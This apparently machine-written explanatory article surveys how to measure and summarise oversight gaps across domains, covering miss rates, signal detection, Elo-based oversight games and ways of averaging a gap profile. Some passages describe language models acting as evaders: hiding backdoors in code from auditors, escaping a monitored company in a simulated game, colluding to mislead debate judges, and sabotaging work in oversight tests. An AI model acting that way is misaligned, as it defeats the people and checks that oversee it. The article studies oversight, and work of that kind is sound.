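# Summarizing Oversight Gaps Across Domains for Deployment Decisions

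## What an oversight gap is and how it is measured

Organisations that use an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually have someone check what it produces. A radiologist rechecks the scans a diagnostic tool has flagged, and an engineer reads the code a model has written before it goes into a product. This checking is usually called oversight. In the European Union it is partly a legal duty, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. Checkers catch errors far better in some kinds of work than in others, and one general-purpose model may write letters, software and laboratory instructions. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a model, and for which work, has to interpret results that vary across these kinds of work.

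Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. They define oversight as effective when harms become less likely and less severe. An *overseer* is whoever checks a model's work and can stop or correct it, whether a person, a team, or people helped by AI tools. In some experiments, researchers give this role to a second AI model. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An error that a reviewer spots but cannot block does the same damage as one nobody saw, so a fair count includes both as misses.

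A *domain* is a class of tasks for which someone measures oversight separately, such as drug dosing or software changes.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

The most useful account of the oversight gap comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Their subject was AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves, and whether human review can keep up with it. *Oversight demand*, in their terms, is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which takes in expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is the oversight that actually takes place. The *oversight gap* is the shortfall between what a domain needs and what it gets:

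$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight demand} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

The formula deliberately leaves out capacity, because an organisation can have able reviewers and good tools and still not do the checking, either because it costs money or because people are negligent. Suppose a team catches 90% of the serious errors in the code it reads, but reads only half the code. If the errors are spread evenly, the team misses 55% of them, with 5% in the half it reads and 50% in the half it doesn't. Testing only the team's skill would give a miss rate of 10%.

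Automation affects all of these quantities. It may free researchers to spend more time on review, although Chan and colleagues note that they could instead spend it building more capable systems. Automation also produces more experiments and code per hour, which raises demand. And researchers who stop doing the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes in it.

Capacity and achievement need different measurements. To measure capacity, Chan and colleagues propose that a company instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled setting and report the percentage of attempts its oversight catches, overall and by type of task. To measure the gap, they propose that the company follow a random sample of real outputs and record what review each one had, which defects were found, when, and how severe they were. The sabotage test can't detect neglect, because everyone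 involved knows that checking matters during the test. The retrospective can detect neglect, but it counts only the defects that later testing finds.

Demand is the hardest of the quantities to specify. Chan and colleagues track only changes in it, because people disagree about how much productivity and money to give up for safety. One way to avoid this problem is to set demand by assuming that the overseer should catch every serious error. The gap is then the share of serious errors that the overseer misses, or the *miss rate*. This makes the gap easy to state but treats all serious errors alike, so the harm each one does has to be accounted for separately.

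### Why a capability gap is not an oversight gap

A *capability gap* is how much better the model is than the overseer at the tasks of a domain. It differs from the oversight gap because checking an answer is a different task from producing one, and in some domains checking is much easier. An overseer may therefore be able to correct a model that is better at the domain's tasks.

The extreme case comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Reading it at ten seconds per line, without sleeping, would take more than five years. Yet one day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification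 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Rubinstein was also writing a guide to the proof for human readers, whose 265-page second draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians could rely on the result while the readable account of it was unfinished, so the oversight gap was close to zero despite an enormous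 capability gap.

People still had to check that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. OpenAI had published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code the month before, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A formal statement can also be long, and one for the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in the library experts have already vetted. Lean gave mathematicians the capacity to check the OpenAI papers, but according to the post, for many of them nobody had yet worked through all the necessary tests.

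A laboratory protocol, the ordered instructions for an experiment, is much harder to check. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM* that a plausible protocol can omit a necessary operation, use an unsuitable material, or rely on a condition that no earlier step has established. The checker usually has to judge the protocol without knowing the experiment's outcome. Comparing it with a trusted protocol doesn't settle whether it is sound, because several different procedures may be legitimate. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on simulating protocols before anyone runs them, describes current evaluation as mainly expert review, with experimental verification the exception. A reviewer could be as good a biologist as the model and still pass a flawed protocol, in which case there is a wide oversight gap but no capability gap.

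General capability still matters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They model skill at a game as flat up to some level of general capability, then rising linearly until it levels off. The slope differs between games, and between the two sides of the same game. In one version of a debate game, for instance, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. The same lead in general capability therefore gives a different advantage in each domain, and someone has to measure the slopes before a capability gap can be used to estimate an oversight gap reliably.

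### Four units

Researchers report gaps in several units, which do not convert freely into one another.

The simplest measure is a *difference in accuracy*. If a model answers 92% of dosing questions correctly and a pharmacist working alone answers 85%, the capability gap is 7 percentage points. Accuracy is a worse measure of checking, because most of what a checker sees is correct. In the test set that Shao and colleagues used, a checker that approved every step of every protocol would be right on 88.53% of the steps but miss every error. If one output in 500 contains a serious error, a checker that approves everything scores 99.8%.

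A *rating difference* borrows the Elo system from chess. Engels and colleagues give each model one rating for its play as overseer, $E_G$, and another for its play as evader, $E_H$. The probability that the overseer wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the overseer has an even chance of winning. A deficit of 200 points lowers that chance to about 24%, and a deficit of 400 points lowers it to about 9%. Ratings allow comparison between pairs of models that have never played each other, and they show how the odds change as both sides improve. But they are a poor measure of how many errors the overseer misses. In one game, the evader has to hide a backdoor (deliberately harmful behaviour) in a program, and it also loses if the program fails its ordinary tests. More capable evaders won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better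 at getting working backdoors past the overseer. The evader's win rate counts broken backdoors as losses along with detected ones, so it understates how often the overseer misses working backdoors.

The *miss rate* is the share of serious errors that the overseer fails to catch. Managers can understand it easily, but it is hard to measure because errors that everyone missed are hard to count. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors. For *LABBench2* (2026), a test of AI systems on biology research, experts took existing protocols and introduced a change that would cause an unambiguous failure, such as a different incubation temperature. They did this to test AI models, but the method would work equally well for testing a human reviewer.

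Because planted errors are few, the miss rate estimated from them is imprecise. A reviewer who misses 16 out of 20 has a measured miss rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes on its own. But waiting for natural errors is often impractical. If a model makes one serious error per thousand protocols, collecting 20 errors would take about 20,000 protocols and some way to find the ones the reviewer missed.

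The last unit is the *shortfall below the best check the evidence allows*. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, starts from balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the share of bad work a checker blocks and the share of sound work it approves. Guessing scores 50%. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records that sound work leaves behind and $P_1$ the distribution that bad work leaves behind. The total variation distance between them, TV, runs from 0, when the records look the same in both cases, to 1, when they never overlap. No checker of any ability can exceed a balanced accuracy of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\text{TV}$. Now write $\text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the largest separation available to a checker with a given stock of knowledge. The total shortfall from perfect checking then splits into three terms, none of them negative:

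$$1 - \text{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TV} - \text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}} - \text{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

Suppose the safe dose of a prescribed drug depends on the patient's weight. If the record omits the weight, no reader can tell whether the order is safe, and that part of the shortfall is irreducible. If the record gives the weight but the reviewer doesn't know the drug's limit per kilogram, the shortfall is one of knowledge. If the reviewer knows the limit but doesn't do the multiplication, the shortfall is one of utilisation.

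Each failing needs its own remedy, and applying the wrong one does not help. Xu's experiments with language models as checkers support this. In a setting where the evidence was decisive and general knowledge was enough to interpret it, nine models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. The whole 39-point shortfall was therefore due to utilisation, meaning the models failed to use the evidence they had. Adding one sentence that named what to check raised the average of seven of these models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Where the record contained no evidence, the same sentence left them at chance, as the bound implies.

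More evidence helped with violations that show up only when someone compares two runs of a system. Models that Xu told to imagine the second run scored 50.4%. When given a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, they averaged 90.0%. In another setting, the models needed a fact that general knowledge could not supply. They scored 49.8%, although the evidence in principle allowed 100%. A reviewer in that position needs to get the missing fact from a reference table or a specialist. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the bound set by the evidence, though with nine models only a large effect would have been detectable.

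Xu uses "oversight gap" only for the second and third terms together, which are the signal that a particular checker does not use. A checker who guesses because the record is blank has a gap of zero under this definition. The definition is fair for judging the checker but gives the wrong figure for a deployment decision, because an error that nobody could have seen harms the patient as much as one the checker missed. Chan and colleagues' wider definition, which counts all oversight that the work needs and does not get, suits that decision better.

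### Why a miss rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it

An overseer can reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything. One automatic checker that Shao and colleagues tested nearly did this, catching 99.92% of the flawed protocols but also flagging 99.78% of the sound ones. It would rank as nearly perfect on miss rate alone, yet its flags carry almost no information. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, says that a test "rewards suspicion" if it scores only hits.

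Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick signals out of noise, separates the two things that go into a miss rate. Let $H$ be the share of errors the overseer catches, so that the miss rate is $1 - H$, and let $FA$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound work the overseer rejects. With $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

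Sensitivity ($d'$) measures how well the overseer tells bad work from good. The criterion ($c$) measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting work, so an overseer with a lower criterion rejects more readily. A miss rate can fall because $d'$ rose, which is an improvement, or merely because $c$ dropped.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed the second of these in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke exactly one, with evidence of the breach always visible. They varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, going from no account to a detailed one cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity changed little (2.42 to 2.66), while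 the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how common errors are. With sound and flawed work in equal numbers, Chen and colleagues calculate that the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. In practice, flawed work is seldom that common. If one output in 200 holds a serious error, the same two pairs of rates mean about 3,000 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. The people whose time the automatic checker was supposed to save usually have to deal with these alarms.

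### Five domains, one decision

A *gap profile* lists the gap in each domain with its uncertainty. The table below shows one for an organisation that uses a single model for five kinds of work. The figures are invented for illustration and cover 10,000 outputs. One harm unit is the harm from one missed error in a letter.

| Domain | Outputs | Serious errors | Miss rate | Harm units per missed error |
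|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters | 5,000 | 50 | 5% | 1 |
| Software changes | 3,000 | 15 | 10% | 10 |
| Legal summaries | 1,500 | 6 | 15% | 20 |
| Drug dosing | 400 | 0.8 | 30% | 500 |
| Laboratory protocols | 100 | 0.1 | 80% | 1,000 |

The fractions are long-run averages. In every 100,000 outputs of all kinds, the model makes eight serious dosing errors and one serious protocol error. For simplicity, the table gives each miss rate as a single number, although in practice the 80% for protocols would be the least certain because there would be so few errors to count. The table also omits false alarms, on the assumption that the organisation can tolerate the false-alarm rates that come with these miss rates.

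The columns rank the domains differently. Letters make up half the work and contain more than two-thirds of the serious errors, but the overseer catches nearly all of those errors. Protocols are one output in a hundred and almost never contain a serious error, but when one does, the overseer usually misses it, and it does a thousand times the harm of a bad letter. An analyst can consider all five rows, but a board or a regulator comparing several systems will probably ask for one number. An average over all outputs, the miss rate of the worst domain, and a total weighted by harm would each give a different impression of the same model. This leaves open which single figure, if any, should go to the person who decides.

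## How much oversight gaps differ between domains

The choice of summary would hardly matter if oversight worked about equally well in every domain. If an organisation's reviewers missed 10% of serious errors in every kind of work, the average and the worst domain would both be 10%. The invented profile assumes a much wider spread, from 5% for letters to 80% for laboratory protocols. Measured miss rates do vary that much, but mostly between tasks within one domain or between different checkers. Very few researchers have tested the same overseers in more than one domain, which is the comparison needed to establish how much oversight gaps differ between domains.

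### Early experiments

Researchers first studied this question as *scalable oversight*, the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. The pairs beat both the people alone and the chatbot alone on a broad academic exam and on questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed.

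Later experiments showed larger differences between tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. They then measured how much of the gap each strong model closed between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach when trained on correct answers. The strong models typically closed about half the gap on standard language tasks, but only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

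In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge debates between stronger ones. The debates helped the judges when the debaters could read a passage that the judges could not. Results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and coding, where the judges had the same information as the debaters. An oversight method could therefore be useful for one kind of question and nearly useless for another.

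### Four games between language models

Engels and colleagues measured how much oversight gaps differ between domains. They had 14 language models, from small open models to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, play four games against one another as overseer and as evader. They measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers.

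In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for backdoors in programs. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third model narrates and rules on the outcome.

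From the results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the overseer.

| Game | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Overseers; debaters gain nothing | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseers, though both sides gain | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Evaders, though both sides gain | 10.0% |
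| Wargames | Overseers; evaders gain almost nothing | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code and Wargames have nearly the same estimate for different reasons. Overseers start with an advantage in Backdoor Code, but evaders gain more from each extra point of general capability and eventually overtake them. In Wargames, overseers gain more, so their poor result must come from starting far behind. The fitted lines imply that if both sides became more capable by the same amount, oversight would improve in Wargames and get worse in Backdoor Code. A single figure for each game doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who expects to replace both the model and its automatic checker next year.

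The estimates also assume a more elaborate arrangement than one overseer facing one system. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

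Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $p_j$ is the overseer's chance of winning step $j$ under the Elo formula. Each added step makes the individual contests easier but creates another chance to fail. Suppose that in some game evaders rate 400 points below overseers of the same general capability, and that each point of general capability adds one rating point on either side. An overseer then has an even chance against a system 400 points more capable. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer at each step has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so the chance of winning both steps is 58%. Adding a third step lowers the chance of winning them all to 56%.

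Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game in their estimates, so a single overseer facing the target directly could do no better, and in some games would do worse.

Debate looks by far the safest of the four, but a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. The estimate of 51.7% is less than two points above guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. One way to put the games on the same footing is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfect play the overseer covers. With $p$ as the success rate and $g$ as the rate from guessing, that share is

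$$\frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

The corrected figure for Debate is 3.4%. For the other games, where $g$ is close to zero, it stays near the published 9.4% to 13.5%. The correction is rough, but it moves Debate from first place to last. Comparing domains requires knowing what an overseer would score in each without checking anything.

These percentages are not very reliable as forecasts. The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points of general capability, so the estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the data. When the models played Backdoor Code, even the strongest evaders did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the steps of a chain are independent, although a mistake in one could make the next more likely to fail.

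The games are also simplified. The models acted as adversaries because the researchers instructed them to, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. People would often find the hidden code obvious. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Labs have since released far more capable models, and nobody appears to have repeated the four games with them.

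### People who check code

In these games, both the overseer and the evader were language models. Experiments with people are smaller, but they more closely resemble an organisation that relies on its staff.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself, to build six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks and contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions, so participants had no grounds to treat a pass as proof that the code was correct.

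The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results, a miss rate of 61%. The miss rate varied much more between tasks than confidence did.

| Task | Defects fixed | Miss rate | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merging overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 92% | 4.08 |
| Building attendance lists | 3 of 12 | 75% | 4.08 |
| Reporting equipment status | 4 of 12 | 67% | 4.00 |
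| Ordering a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 55% | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 50% | 3.83 |
| Totalling bills | 9 of 12 | 25% | 4.50 |

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so it treated a member with a charge and an equal refund as still owing money. In the class-times task, it merged two classes when one began at the exact moment the other ended. Both are ordinary programming mistakes, and Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed in their pilot sessions that the class-times mistake was so much harder to find. With about a dozen people per task, the miss rates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 99% for class times and from 9% to 53% for billing. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The order of the four tasks in between is much less certain.

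Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were about as confident in their work on class times, where one in twelve succeeded, as on attendance lists, where three in twelve did. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. An organisation that asked its reviewers how well oversight was going in each domain would probably have received nearly the same answer for all of them.

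Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, so inaction does not explain the failures. In 40 cases they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of the 35 and fixed it in 26. Two other participants found and fixed a defect in other ways. The process failed most often before participants had any useful evidence, because many reran the supplied example or just asked the agent to check its own work. A record of whether review took place would have shown nearly all these cases as reviewed.

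Each participant encountered only two silent defects, so different tasks had mostly different participants. But 16 of the 36 participants fixed one of their defects and missed the other. This is direct evidence that the same overseer can succeed at one task and fail at another within software changes, which the invented profile would treat as one domain.

Skill and experience mattered too. The six beginners fixed 17% of their defects, compared with 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions fared. Some of that rise may reflect practice, but either way a miss rate depends on who is tested and when, as well as on the domain.

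### Physicians and a failing classifier

In one medical experiment, the domain stayed fixed while the AI system got worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers set its advice to be right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

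The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant overriding the system. Participants therefore missed about 42% of the system's errors, compared with the 50% they would have missed by guessing at random.

Oversight also reduced accuracy when the system worked well. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the 90% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. Working back from the averages, they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations. Their miss rate for that block would be almost meaningless because the block contained only one wrong recommendation.

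Half the participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which should keep people thinking for themselves, but in the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers were no less accurate late in the experiment than early on, so they could have resisted the bad advice but often followed it. Only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

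The order of the blocks and the speed of the decline were artificial. The last block also paired sounds with pictures from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the results can't show how much of the final drop came from the bad advice alone. Schlicker and colleagues tested only one isolated medical task, without patients or other clinical information, so they can't tell us whether oversight of heart sounds is better or worse than oversight of anything else. Their experiment still shows that a figure measured while a system is working well can be wrong for the same reviewers and domain once the system malfunctions.

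### Comparing planted-error tests

Results from other fields also suggest that experts miss many errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI checkers of clinical notes. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgments.

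These catch rates, near 30% for patient messages, 39% for code, 44% for teaching videos and 58% for heart sounds, don't reliably rank the domains, because each comes from different overseers facing errors that different researchers chose. In the coding experiment alone, catch rates ran from 8% to 75%, a range that includes all four figures. Planting different errors could easily reverse the order.

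Automatic checkers allow a fairer comparison between fields because one system can examine work from each under the same instructions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers, using 177 planted errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning. Among the errors that the paper calls general issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a structured set of instructions caught 72.7% in astrophysics and 84.4% in machine learning. A system called Skepthical caught nearly the same share in both fields, 82.2% and 84.4%. Whether the two fields have different oversight gaps therefore depends partly on which checker an organisation uses.

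The differences between checkers were much larger than this. Two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors planted in machine learning and did no better in astrophysics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar spread within a single discipline after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

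The 71 is hard to interpret because Litvak did not measure false alarms. Even so, changing the checker within one field shifted the result more than changing the field did for either of the two strongest checkers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. A report that gives a domain's miss rate without naming who or what did the checking omits something at least as important as the domain.

### Success rates by domain

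Companies publish figures on how well models do the work more often than figures on how well that work is checked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's own agents performed at AI research between August and mid-October. They completed, without human help, an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) repeated these figures and reported that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over.

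These figures measure capability, but they include no success rate for people doing the same tasks, so they don't measure a capability gap. Comparisons of models with human experts would provide that rate, but they still wouldn't measure the oversight gap.

Using success rates as a substitute could lead an organisation to focus its oversight on the wrong domain. Suppose its reviewers catch 90% of the failures in serving code, where faults soon become visible, but only half of the failures in monitoring. With OpenAI's success rates, 7.5% of serving tasks would end in an uncaught failure, against 10.5% of monitoring tasks. Monitoring would have the higher rate of uncaught failures even though the model is much better at it. These catch rates are made up, and real ones can't be worked out from OpenAI's figures.

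Because of the rise in success rate between March and October, miss rates measured on March's errors might not hold for October's, even with the same reviewers. A model that succeeds twice as often will probably fail in different places, and its remaining errors may be harder to see.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have measured the same overseers, or even the same oversight arrangement, across a wide range of safety-critical domains such as drug dosing, laboratory protocols and critical software. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), find large empirical gaps across the field. Most of the work they reviewed is either largely conceptual or made up of controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Litvak released the psychology papers and the errors planted in them so that others could build a test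 covering several disciplines.

Oversight gaps are hard to compare across domains partly because reviewers specialize. A pharmacist can't sensibly review laboratory protocols, so using the same reviewers everywhere would put most of them outside their field in most domains. For a deployment decision, it makes more sense to keep the method the same and test the reviewers who would actually do the work in each domain. The method would be to plant errors of comparable severity, give reviewers a normal amount of time, and record false alarms. Agreeing on comparable severity is probably the hardest part. Matching errors by how difficult they are to find instead would erase the differences the study is meant to measure.

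Another obstacle is the amount of reviewing required. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 62 planted errors in each domain. If only one output in 20 contains an error, to keep reviewers from expecting them, reviewers have to read about 1,240 outputs per domain, or 6,200 for a profile of five domains. The number rises when each reviewer sees many of the errors, because one person's misses tend to resemble one another. Even 5% is far above the error rates in the invented profile, where reviewers would see one serious dosing error in 500 orders and might be much less alert.

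## Averages and what they allow to be offset

Averaging is the usual way to turn a profile into one number. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on production work, uses the plain mean of six domain scores as its overall score, regardless of how many tasks each domain contains. Statisticians mostly do the same when they combine health, income and other measures into a single index of national wellbeing, according to da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues' *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026).

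The invented profile has two obvious averages. Counting each domain equally gives

$$\frac{5 + 10 + 15 + 30 + 80}{5} = 28\%$$

and counting each domain by its share of the model's outputs gives the use-weighted average:

$$0.50 \times 5 + 0.30 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 15 + 0.04 \times 30 + 0.01 \times 80 = 9.75\%$$

Reviewers miss 80% of the serious errors in laboratory protocols, but a board that saw only the 9.75% average across all the work would probably conclude that they catch about nine in ten. Real profiles can be just as uneven. In *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 model complied with requests for help with harmful projects 44% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 8% for human trafficking to 93% for surveillance.

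The case for reporting an average rests on three premises:

1. The domains share a scale, so that a percentage point means the same thing in each.
2. A gain in one domain may make up for a loss in another.
3. The weights fit the decision.

The first two are easy to confuse. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, a paper on what test results can support, Reynolds (2026) treats them as separate requirements and calls them commensurability and compensability.

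### A common scale

An analyst can add up the five miss rates because they are all percentages, but as Reynolds points out, putting two scores on the same scale from zero to one doesn't make equal differences on it equal amounts of improvement. In the invented profile, one percentage point of miss rate represents half a missed error per 10,000 outputs in letters, but only a thousandth of a missed error in protocols. The average therefore combines points that differ by a factor of 500 in the number of errors they represent, without accounting for how much harm each error does.

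An organisation can make this premise true by converting the miss rates into a measure that means the same in every domain. Counts of missed errors are enough if all errors are about equally bad. If they aren't, someone has to decide how many bad letters are as serious as one bad protocol.

### Permission to offset

Even if everyone accepts that conversion, the organisation must still decide whether it may trade one domain against another. A hospital could value a confusing letter and a wrong dose on the same scale and still refuse to accept worse dosing in exchange for better letters, because the patients who receive the wrong dose gain nothing from the letters. Conversely, a manager may be willing to accept more software bugs in return for fewer mistakes in letters, but have no agreed rate of exchange.

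A summary allows *compensation* when a good result in one domain can offset a bad one in another. Every weighted average allows it, and the weights determine how much improvement in one domain is needed to offset a worse result in another. In the use-weighted average, letters count fifty times as much as protocols. Reducing the miss rate in letters from 5% to 3.4% would improve the average by 0.8 points, as much as catching every protocol error that reviewers now miss.

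Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that uses an AI system to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The firm will tolerate substantive defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos. After review, defects remain in 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses and 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. Reynolds approves the system only for termination clauses, because good memos on that topic don't help a client who needs advice on notice. A citation that cannot be traced to a source is a red line in either kind of memo, even if the rest of the memo states the law correctly.

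Averaging these results could lead the firm to reject the good use or approve the bad one. The pooled defect rate is 4.75%, which is over the limit, so a firm that looked only at that rate would reject both uses. If nine in ten requests were about termination clauses, the same two defect rates would average 1.35%, and the firm would approve both.

Offsetting is easiest to defend when the same people bear both kinds of loss and can correct the errors. For example, a company that sends customers two kinds of routine letter can reasonably care only about the total number of mistakes. Offsetting is much harder to defend across the whole invented profile, where some errors require only an apology and others injure people.

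### Weights

The choice of weights determines what the average measures. The table adds a third option, weighting each domain by its share of the serious errors.

| Weights | Average | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| Equal | 28% | The miss rate to expect in a domain picked at random |
| Share of outputs | 9.75% | The miss rate to expect in the domain of an output picked at random |
| Share of serious errors | 7.3% | The share of all serious errors that reviewers miss |

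The share of all errors missed is lower than 9.75% because letters, where reviewers do best, contain more errors per output than any other domain. Most readers would probably mistake the 9.75% for that share.

Equal weights suit someone who has no idea which domains people will use, such as a developer about to release a general-purpose model. But the result depends on where someone happened to draw the boundaries between domains. If the organisation split letters into letters to customers and letters to suppliers, each with a miss rate of 5%, the equal-weight average would fall from 28% to 24.2%, even though the same reviewers were doing the same work.

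The choice of weights can change which system comes out ahead. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) reports results for systems it calls Grok and Astra on fourteen benchmarks, divided unevenly among coding, co-work and reasoning. With equal weight on each benchmark, Grok leads by 22.18 to 21.35. With equal weight on each of the three domains, Astra leads by 25.20 to 21.14. Both rankings are valid, because the first compares performance on a typical benchmark and the second compares performance in a typical domain.

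Weighting domains by use avoids the boundary problem, because splitting a domain also splits its share of the work. But it makes the average depend on the workload. If the organisation doubled its volume of letters and changed nothing else, the use-weighted average would fall to 8.2%. A comparison between this year's figure and last year's therefore needs fixed weights, or it will mix changes in oversight with changes in what people use the model for.

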